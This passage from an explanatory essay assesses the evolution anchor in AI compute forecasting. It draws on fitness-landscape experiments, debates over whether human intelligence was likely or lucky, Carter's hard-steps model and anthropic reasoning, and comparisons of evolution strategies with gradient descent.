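For most of the past century, biologists could only guess at the shape of real landscapes. In 2023, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues mapped one in detail in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited the gene for an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to survive, changing nine neighbouring DNA bases to all 4^9, or 262,144, possible combinations. They grew the bacteria in six parallel cultures with a low dose of trimethoprim, an antibiotic that blocks this enzyme, and sequenced the gene before and after. Versions that became more common were fitter. They obtained a fitness value for 99.7% of the versions.

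About 93% of the versions of the gene barely worked. Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks in the largest connected part of the landscape, which contains 135,178 versions. That is about as many peaks as they would expect if fitness were random, and 408 of them were less fit than the natural version of the gene.

In simulations, more than three-quarters of populations reached one of the 74 highest peaks, though chance determined which. Wright would have expected most of them to get stuck on the low peaks. Uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 93,597 versions, or 69% of the landscape, but to a typical low peak from only 28. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, only slightly more than the 6.06 it would have taken on a smooth landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with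 slopes so wide that many populations start out on them. James O'Dwyer, a theoretical ecologist, told the magazine that nobody could have taken this for granted.

Other recent work has found many peaks in similar landscapes. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* covers 17,765 versions of a short piece of DNA where a protein binds to switch a gene off. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* covers binding sites for three proteins that control many genes. Both measure how strongly a site affects its gene, which is only a stand-in for fitness.

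| Landscape | Peaks | Peaks at least as good as the natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme under trimethoprim | 514 | 106 (21%) |
| TetR binding site | 2,092 | 58 (3%) |
| CRP binding site | 2,154 | 61 (3%) |
| Fis binding site | 2,312 | 172 (7%) |
| IHF binding site | 2,453 | 199 (8%) |

A separate team studied the same enzyme as Papkou's team. According to *How far can you go?*, a review of measured protein landscapes, they also found extensive epistasis and a highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting sequences.

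These findings may suggest that evolution is an efficient search, but Srivastava and colleagues doubt that the usual measurements show how easily a population reaches high peaks. Researchers often count the peaks, or the genotypes with an uphill path to a peak. Neither count measures how often a population takes those paths. Higher peaks generally have more genotypes leading to them, even on landscapes where populations seldom reach those peaks.

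They propose a measure based on where populations end up:

navigational ruggedness = 1 − Σ (chance of reaching a peak × its height relative to the highest peak)

Suppose a landscape has two peaks, one 40% as high as the other. If three-quarters of populations reach the high peak, the ruggedness is 1 − (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4), or 0.15. If only a quarter do, it is 0.45. An unweighted average of the two peak heights would be the same in both cases. So far Srivastava and colleagues have compared the measures only on small artificial landscapes with 256 genotypes each.

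The greater difficulty in applying these findings to brains is the size of the landscape. Papkou and colleagues varied three amino acids in one enzyme and measured fitness in the presence of one antibiotic. A single gene of 1,000 bases has about 10^602 possible versions. Measuring one version for every FLOP in Cotra's estimate would cover almost none of them.

Biologists also can't safely extrapolate from a small piece of a landscape to the whole. Additional genes and gene versions can provide ways around a valley, as C did in Kaznatcheev's example. But in one set of models that Srivastava and colleagues describe, allowing more versions of each gene made populations less likely to reach the highest peak, even though it created more uphill paths to it.

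### What the shape of the landscape does to a compute budget

Forecasters who use the anchor as an upper bound treat spare orders of magnitude as a safety margin, but how much safety they provide depends on the fitness landscape. If the search time grows with the square of the number of genes, ten extra orders of magnitude of compute allow a search involving 100,000 times as many genes. If the time doubles with each extra gene, the same increase allows only 33 more genes. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of growth applies can't say whether 10^41 FLOP is far more than enough or far too little.

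Whether engineers can get the compute savings they hope for also depends on the landscape. Cotra suggested using smaller populations than nature did. In large populations, a harmful mutation can persist in a few individuals until one of them acquires a second mutation that more than makes up for it. The population then crosses a valley that would have stopped a simple adaptive walk. Small populations can cross valleys too, because drift sometimes spreads a harmful mutation to every member. In one simulation study, the first peak a population reached was often highest at intermediate population sizes. Sex speeds up the climb but can then trap a population on a peak by breaking up the rare combinations of mutations that would let it leave. Cutting the population a thousandfold to save compute could therefore lead to a better or a worse peak.

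*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories of how people make hard decisions quickly. In each, evolution has given the mind mechanisms that make the decisions easy. The paper shows that finding the right mechanisms is intractable for evolution, so the theories only move the difficulty from the mind to evolution. In a fourth theory, the mind solves the hard problems itself, and evolution only has to select general problem-solving ability, which is tractable. If human intelligence is mostly general, the search for it may have been easier than a search for many specialised skills. This is only a hint, because the results concern idealised problems and a tractable problem can still take an enormous amount of computation.

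### The space of possible brains

Jennifer Lin came to a similar difficulty through computer science. She proposed another way to estimate the computation evolution's search would take in her review of Cotra's report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a researcher would first define the space of brain designs that evolution explored, then calculate how much computation various search methods would need to find a human-like brain in it. Trying every design in turn would give an upper bound.

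Lin didn't think anyone could take the first step. Evolution seemed to her to have searched a much larger space than the AI designs of 2020 covered, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards through a complicated network. The rules governing its moment-to-moment activity also seem more complicated than those of a neural network, and its structure changes over a lifetime. If researchers chose too narrow a space, it might contain nothing intelligent, and if they chose too broad a one, it might be impossible to search. Even if someone could in principle state evolution's possibilities in advance, the practical problem of specifying a space to search would remain.

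In the comments on *a review of the bio anchors report*, one reader called the argument important but disagreed with it. The reader thought the dispute was over how likely it is that the brain depends on some special design that current methods lack and a simulated evolution would probably miss. Lin seemed to put this at about 50% and Cotra at 10%, while the reader thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI progress. None of these numbers comes from a measurement. Lin accepted the reader's description of the dispute. Her main point was that anyone who thinks the chance is high will be almost unmoved by the rest of Cotra's calculation. Her 50% also matches the figure that Cotra couldn't see anyone defending for the last row of her table, which covers requirements beyond every anchor.

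### The route that evolution found

The natural reply is that evolution produced human intelligence within 600 million years of the first neurons. However hard the landscape may be in general, it had at least one route from a simple nervous system to ours. The worst cases described by Kaznatcheev and by Chatterjee and colleagues therefore can't apply to the route our ancestors took, unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky.

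This reply is strong for a rerun on the same landscape, but an engineer's simulation would have a different landscape. The landscape depends on how DNA produces a body, which mutations are possible and how other species behave. Someone who replaces genes and embryos with a simpler code to save computation also replaces the neutral networks and the ways around valleys, which could make the search harder. For the biomorphs, for example, uphill paths to the target were plentiful, but few populations reached it, perhaps partly because each gene could change by only one unit at a time.

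A simpler code could also make the search easier, since engineers can choose one in which small changes have small effects and replace it if the search stalls. The landscape objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in the best estimate, but not to raise or lower it. The objection does more damage to the upper bound, because evolution's success is weaker evidence that a simulation would succeed if the simulation leaves out the biology that made evolution's search possible. Simulating that biology could take far more computation than simulating the neurons, and nobody knows how much of it the search needed.

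## Was human intelligence a likely outcome or a lucky one?

Human brains evolved from simple nervous systems, but one success on one planet doesn't show how often evolution would succeed. Biologists have good evidence that fairly clever animals evolve readily once neurons exist. They know much less about how readily something like a crow or an ape evolves into something as intelligent as a human. Part of the disagreement is about what people can infer from their own existence, which isn't a biological question.

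Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP covers a single run of evolution, so it is too low if human intelligence was a lucky outcome. If each run has a probability p of producing human-level intelligence, one success takes 1/p runs on average, so a chance of one in a thousand would raise the budget to 10^44 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom describe a much worse case, which they call Hard Intelligence, where only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces such intelligence and no possible budget would be enough.

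However, an engineer wouldn't have to repeat all of our ancestors' luck. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so the origins of life and of complex cells could have been extremely improbable without increasing the compute needed to rerun evolution.

### Why many biologists think we were lucky

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that even a planet much like the Earth would almost certainly produce nothing like humans, because evolution depends mostly on accidents and has no fixed set of outcomes and no tendency towards intelligence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) counts this among the oldest arguments against searching for alien signals.

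The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar case in a 1995 exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Of the roughly 50 billion species that Mayr estimated have lived on Earth, only one evolved high intelligence. Eyes that form images, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, and Mayr thought them "not at all improbable".

Sagan replied that there may be so many paths to intelligence that one of them probably succeeds, even if each is very unlikely. He also argued that either the Earth is a fair sample and other planets should resemble it, or nobody, including Mayr, can extrapolate from one planet.

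Mayr's ratio gives the chance that any one species becomes highly intelligent, but the anchor depends on the chance that at least one species on a planet does. If each of 50 billion species had an independent one in 50 billion chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Mayr's count is therefore compatible with intelligence being likely, but it is equally compatible with odds a billion times worse, because people could only hold this debate on a planet where intelligence had evolved. For the same reason, Sagan couldn't treat the Earth as a fair sample.

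Stephen Jay Gould made the case for luck with its best-known image, rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. He expected any replay to lead "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", and thought the chance of anything like human intelligence "vanishingly small". The first claim doesn't imply the second, since a different road could still lead to intelligence. The word "contingency" blurs this distinction. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that it can mean either an unlikely event or one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely once that event has happened.

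### Intelligence in other lineages

Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of life. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he collects cases where separate lineages arrived at the same solution, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, bacteria and archaea each evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail. On this view, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, replaying evolution would give more or less the same result, with history changing only minor details.

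Moravec pointed out that intelligence is partly convergent, meaning that some forms of it evolved independently in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom give three examples of clever animals whose ancestors split from ours long ago.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual signals, tool use |
| Crow | About 300 million years ago | Tool making; a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food |
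| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising itself in a mirror |

The ancestor we share with octopuses and nematodes was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do.

Crows are a less obvious case, because birds and mammals might both have inherited the basis of their intelligence from their shared ancestor. Mammals, birds and reptiles all process sensory information through a similar chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain; the second combines them; and the third sends the result elsewhere. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced when and where these neurons form in chick, mouse and gecko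 embryos. In one of the chick's main circuits, the receiving neurons form first, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. That chick circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic brain than the mouse's does.

Marco Grillo and his colleagues concluded that advanced brain circuits in birds and mammals evolved separately and came to work alike. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Grillo compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. They didn't evolve entirely independently, since the neurons that inhibit others are very similar in chicks and mice. *Conscious birds* also notes that the cortex-like layers and columns in bird brains occur only in the sensory areas.

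Birds' brains are designed differently and seem very capable for their size. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots with brains of 1 to 25 grams match the cognitive abilities of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. *NSF Workshop Report* makes the more cautious claim that crows are comparable to some primates.

None of these animals does mathematics or builds radios. Some linguists think that human language depends on a distinct mental operation, "merge", which combines two items into a unit that can be combined with others. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that if merge required a particular set of mutations, none of them useful alone, it could have been extraordinarily improbable. Other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did. Researchers can't use convergence to decide between these views, because no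 other living species has a comparable language.

### Replays of evolution in the laboratory

Biologists can replay the history of bacteria, though not that of animals. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They live in flasks with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally feed on when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) calls this inability a defining trait of the species.

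In an *E. coli* evolution experiment, one of twelve populations began to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations, or about 15 years. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the other eleven still hadn't done so after 30 years. The experiment has since passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

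Lenski's laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so it could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported finding no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. Some change that made citrate use possible, or at least far more likely, must therefore have happened by generation 20,000. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* quotes Lenski calling this perhaps the most rigorous demonstration of contingency in evolution.

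The final mutation was fairly ordinary. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces it to an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of a silent gene for taking in citrate next to a switch that works when oxygen is present.

The microbiologists Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much luck was involved when bacteria in Lenski's flasks evolved the ability to use citrate. They point to experiments their laboratory published in 2016, which selected directly for citrate use. The first mutants appeared within as few as 12 generations, and 46 independent lines acquired the ability. So an innovation can look like a rare accident when selection mostly rewards something else (in Lenski's flasks, growing quickly on glucose) but be almost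 routine when an experimenter selects for it.

Even on Lenski's reading, an engineer could make up for this kind of luck with more runs. If human intelligence had needed one accident with a one in twelve chance, the engineer would need about twelve runs, raising the compute budget by one order of magnitude. Six such accidents in a row would take about three million runs. We can't learn from the bacteria how many accidents our own ancestors needed.

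### What people can infer from existing

Every civilisation that asks whether intelligence is hard to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, a bias known as an observation selection effect. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. We wouldn't expect to see bats and dolphins using sonar if it were extremely hard to evolve, but we would observe our own intelligence even if intelligence were extremely hard to evolve.

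Philosophers have two main rules for correcting this bias. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in a group called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who knows this then learns that their room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

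| | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads before learning the room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Chance of heads after learning it is 1 to 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under self-sampling, a person's existence is no evidence about how the coin landed, but a low room number is evidence for heads. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, and only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and the low room number then makes the two equally likely.

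The same reasoning applies to planets. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all its members come from planets where evolution succeeded, however rare those planets are. Under self-sampling, our existence alone therefore gives no reason to reject Hard Intelligence. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence against it, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

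Many people think this rule must be wrong because it can overwhelm almost any evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives the slightest credence to a universe with infinitely many people like us should become certain of it. Defenders accept these consequences. For them, the possibility that human evolution was lucky does little to undermine the compute estimate based on it, though the rule still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

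### Why octopuses are better evidence than we are

Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from things that didn't have to happen for us to be here. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, humans would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so intelligent octopuses are evidence that worm-like animals can evolve considerable intelligence without extraordinary luck.

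An AI's success at settling open problems in mathematics is also evidence free of the selection effect that applies to human intelligence, because our existence didn't depend on that success.

The evidence from animals has gaps, however. Octopuses and humans inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and may also have inherited some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible. This happened with eyes, which evolved many times but always used light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some control genes, that were already present in the ancestor of all animals with eyes. If comb jellies did evolve neurons separately from us, then neurons themselves weren't a freak accident. The dispute over the first branch of the animal tree therefore matters more here than it does for Cotra's total, which it hardly changes.

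The intelligent lineages also shared a planet, so the same events may have affected several of them. Elephants, crows and humans may all have evolved large brains because an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, though this is probably less true of octopuses. An octopus's or a crow's intelligence might also rest on methods that don't extend to human-level thought, just as a program that beats everyone at chess may be no help with anything else.

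The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence isn't strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to build a civilisation tends to take over the places where a second might evolve, and humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed to the timing as another clue. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. The Sun's ageing and the evolution of brains are unrelated, so it is odd that they take similar lengths of time.

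Carter argued that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has. If it usually took far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the planet lasts, the match would be a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do will mostly produce it late.

He modelled this with hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose average waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing n of them in sequence by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. The time left over at the end is then, on average:

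time left = habitable lifetime ÷ (n + 1)

With 5.6 billion years in total and 1.1 billion left, the number of steps, n, is about four. Other estimates range from four to six. Models with as many as twelve steps can still fit, but even seven is somewhat implausible, because only about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence, (4.5/5.6)^7, would have done so as early as ours.

The economist Robin Hanson explained why we can learn little from the timing of evolutionary steps about how hard each one was. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about attempts that open all five in time. In one such attempt, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three took similar times even though the hardest is a hundred times harder than the easiest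 of them, and a lock that took a million years on average would look the same.

The model therefore limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. It rules out hundreds or thousands of separate lucky accelerations in evolution, because intelligence would then almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of the Earth's habitable life.

### What the timing implies about rarity

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possibilities and reweights them by how well each predicts the data. They used the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. Before taking the dates into account, they assumed the average wait for each transition could be anywhere from a few minutes to 10^19 years, with every order of magnitude equally likely.

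In the version with all four transitions, only 0.03% of the final probability went to waiting times that would give an Earth-like planet more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. About 89% went to waiting times that would make the chance less than one in 10^24, and the observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars.

Much of that pessimism came from the assumptions Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made before considering the data. Those assumptions already gave an 82% probability that intelligence had less than a 1% chance of evolving, because four independent waiting times that might be enormous are unlikely all to be short. The dates of the transitions can rule out very quick ones, but they fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10^19. The researchers acknowledge that their upper limit on the average wait is arbitrary. For their final estimate to give even a 10%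 probability that the chance of intelligence was better than one in ten, they would have had to exclude average waits above about 16 billion years per transition, which they consider unreasonably strict.

The result is also about planets rather than simulations that start with neurons. Three of the four transitions came before the first neurons, so an engineer could skip them. The calculation mainly shows that the fourth wasn't very quick.

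### Whether the Earth caused the delay

Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can suggest several reasons. They complain that astrophysicists, economists and futurists have promoted the hard-steps model with little response from evolutionary biologists.

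Their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. Open fires need about 88%. So the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history, and we arrived late because that period began late. An engineer running a simulation can set the oxygen level, so this kind of delay would add nothing to the compute budget.

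Mills and colleagues also question whether an innovation that appears only once must be improbable, because other instances may have died out without a trace. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic machinery when an ancestor absorbed a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

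An early success can also prevent later ones. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the ability, and their oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that intelligence was impossible until there was enough oxygen and then until vertebrates had reached land. This made quick transitions more likely, but they still found a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. They prefer Carter's model because it explains several long delays with a single assumption, whereas a geological explanation needs a separate reason for each one.

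Mills and colleagues remove much of the support that the late arrival of humans gave the model, though they don't claim to have refuted it. If something else explains the delay, the dates are no longer good evidence that intelligence is rare, but they aren't evidence that it is common either. Their alternative works only if the rise in oxygen was itself likely.

### Erdil's correction for luck

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil tries to estimate how much the anchor should increase to account for luck. He starts from a model Hanson built to explain why we see no alien civilisations. On Erdil's reading, the model implies that about one planet in 10^20 produces an expanding civilisation within ten billion years. Restarting evolution until it succeeded would then multiply the compute by 10^20.

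The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) pointed out that one long run is usually worth much more than many short ones, because it keeps the progress already made. Under Carter's model, doubling the length of a run that requires N hard steps makes success 2^N times as likely. To raise the chance from one in 10^20 to roughly even, a run has to be about 10^(20/N) times as long, a correction of 20/N orders of magnitude.

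| Number of hard steps | Correction (orders of magnitude) | Corrected anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

More hard steps mean a smaller correction because the total improbability is fixed at one in 10^20. The more steps share it, the less improbable each one is.

Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, and report Erdil's conclusion that luck adds at most about six orders of magnitude. They warn that this conclusion depends heavily on Hanson's model. It also assumes that a long run never gets permanently stuck. Shulman and Bostrom describe how a run could get stuck. If animals with the first nervous system to evolve fill every available niche, but that nervous system can't support high intelligence,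 a better one may never evolve. The engineer would then have to start again, because more time wouldn't help.

Erdil's lower figure is no correction at all, because he thinks the abilities relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. With five of them in 5.6 billion years, the chance that a particular one would take 10 million years or less is about 1%, so the change from ape to human was probably not a hard step. A gap that short would be typical only if there had been hundreds of hard steps.

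This argument assumes that the step couldn't have begun before apes existed. If any clever animal could have taken it, and such animals had existed for 100 million years, the chance rises to about 9%, which is much less remarkable. Erdil was unsure whether the argument worked.

An easy route from ape to human doesn't help an engineer who starts from worms unless the route from worm to ape was also free of hard steps. Octopuses and crows are the best evidence that most of it was. If the first nervous systems had no hidden advantage, this evidence and the timing of human evolution make a small correction to the compute estimate more plausible than one of six orders of magnitude.

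### Which parts biology can settle

More research could narrow the range. Evidence that a supposed hard step had a second, independent origin would show that it isn't astronomically unlikely. We already know this about multicellular life, which arose separately 40 or so times. Comparisons of octopus, bird and mammal brains could show how much the three inherited from their common ancestor. Geologists could establish when each step first became possible.

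Fossils cannot show whether self-sampling or self-indication is right, or how much prior probability to give a waiting time of 10^19 years. Those choices can change the estimated chance of intelligence by far more than any biological discovery is likely to. A forecaster who accepts self-indication can keep Cotra's figure and perhaps add a few orders of magnitude. A forecaster who rejects it has no firm limit on how much to add, and should put some probability on luck so extreme that no feasible number of reruns would be enough to produce intelligence.

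## How does natural selection compare with the methods that train AI?

Cotra's evolution anchor depends on the hypothesis that the training methods of 2020 were roughly as efficient as natural selection. Experiments suggest that gradient descent is far more efficient when engineers can calculate how each parameter affects the error. When only a score is available, as in evolution, much of that advantage disappears. The largest known training run used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so the anchor now looks much too high as an estimate. It could still be a valid upper bound, but one too loose to help much with forecasting.

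### One result per life, or a slope for every parameter

Natural selection acts on one result from an animal's life, the number of offspring it leaves. That number reflects the whole genotype at once, so it doesn't show which mutations helped, and bad luck can make it misleading.

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs, 3 and 1, by one parameter each and adds the results. Both parameters start at 1, so the output is 4. If the right answer is 2 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter, which is 12 for the first and 4 for the second. Lowering the parameters in that proportion, to 0.4 and 0.8, makes the output exactly 2. A search that worked by selection would have only the error, 4, and would have to try variants to find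 which changes reduced it.

In a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes by working backwards from the error. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network. An engineer finding the same slopes by trial would have to change one parameter at a time, so a network with a million parameters would need about a million runs.

A population finds the direction of improvement by producing many variants, most of which die out, while backpropagation calculates it. But backpropagation works only if engineers know how the error depends on each parameter, and nobody has a formula linking a gene to a number of grandchildren. Grimmer's proof that gradient descent with the right noise can simulate an evolving population is consistent with these differences.

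### Training networks by random variation

Engineers can measure what the slopes are worth by training the same kind of network without them. The usual method is called evolution strategies. The program makes many copies of a network, changes every parameter in each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + α ÷ (nσ) × Σ (score of a copy × its random changes)

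Here n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the random changes and α sets the step size. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) calls this method "guess and check" and says it has very little to do with biological evolution. Each generation has a single parent, and even copies that perform badly influence the next generation. Natural selection probably gains less information from each trial than this method does.

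The estimated direction is very noisy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give its expected error for a block of d parameters and N independent random directions:

squared error = (d + 1) ÷ N × squared length of the true slope

For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical size in a large language model, estimating the slope from a thousand directions gives an error about 130 times as large as the slope.

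Training can still succeed, because the errors of successive steps partly cancel. *Evolution Strategies and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a set of slides, describes a network with 3.3 million parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 copies per step. The estimated direction had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true one, yet the network reached 97% accuracy. (Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies the same 3.9% if the copies came in 5,000 pairs with opposite changes, which is a common arrangement.)

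In OpenAI's preliminary tests on the same digits, evolution strategies took up to 1,000 times as long to learn as backpropagation. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) also doesn't recommend evolution strategies as a replacement for gradient descent on such tasks, where every example comes with the right answer.

The gap is much smaller in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for what it does. A game's rules don't provide slopes, so gradient-based methods have to estimate them from samples too. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games. On most of them, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much play as a standard method called A3C to match its final results, but only about a third as much computation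 for the same amount of play. With roughly equal computation, evolution strategies did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

### Language models trained by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, which means training existing models further on a particular task. Researchers had doubted for years that the method could handle networks with billions of parameters. The task was Countdown, which involves reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. With only 30 copies of the model per step and the same number of training examples, evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models tested. The accuracy of the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with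 55.1% for the best reinforcement learning result.

Thirty random directions may be enough to improve a model, even in a space of 7 billion dimensions. Salimans and colleagues had suggested that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score, rather than on the number of parameters. For example, feeding a network every input twice doubles the number of parameters to set but makes the problem no harder. A model that has already learned language may need to change in only a few directions. Gradient descent had done that earlier learning, so the Countdown results don't show that selection could have produced the model in the first place.

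In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tried training a language model from scratch. Their method, EGGROLL, simplifies the random changes made to each copy of the model so that a graphics chip can test a huge number of copies at once. They used up to 1,048,576 copies to train a small network to predict text one character at a time. Its error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation, but the training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Training with two copies per step gave much worse results, so the large population mattered here. The comparison with backpropagation isn't exact, because the two networks had different designs, and the evolved one did all its arithmetic in whole numbers, which makes backpropagation difficult.

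| Task | Result for evolution strategies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (OpenAI) | Up to 1,000 times slower | Backpropagation |
| Atari games (Salimans and colleagues) | 3 to 10 times as much play, a third of the computation for each unit of play | A3C |
| Language model from scratch (Sarkar and colleagues) | Slightly lower error for 180 times the GPU-hours | Backpropagation |
| Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model (Sarkar and colleagues) | 35% correct against 23%, with equal hardware and time | GRPO |
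| Countdown, 7-billion-parameter model (Qiu and colleagues) | 66.8% correct against 55.1%, with equal training examples | PPO, the better of the two methods |

Some of the inefficiency is easy to remove. EGGROLL tests each random change together with its opposite. Kaya and Hashemi instead compared each copy's score with the average of the others, which roughly halved the squared error for the same number of tests. After about 29 hours of training, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% on a set of mathematics problems with their method, compared with 44.7% with the original EGGROLL.

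In these experiments, gradient descent had an advantage of two or three orders of magnitude when exact slopes were available. Reducing the anchor by that much would leave 10^38 to 10^39 FLOP. The true saving could be much larger, since natural selection is a cruder method than evolution strategies and the tests used small networks. But nobody has measured it, and it could be close to zero for skills that can be learned only from a score.

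Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% partly because of this advantage. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he adds that engineers can build human knowledge into a system and so skip large parts of evolution. A second set of weights, closer to his overall view, gives the anchor 5%. In both sets the six anchors' weights add up to 90%, so he kept Cotra's 10% for requirements beyond all of them. He disputed the anchor as an estimate, and his reasons don't challenge its use as an upper bound.

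### Why programmers don't evolve software

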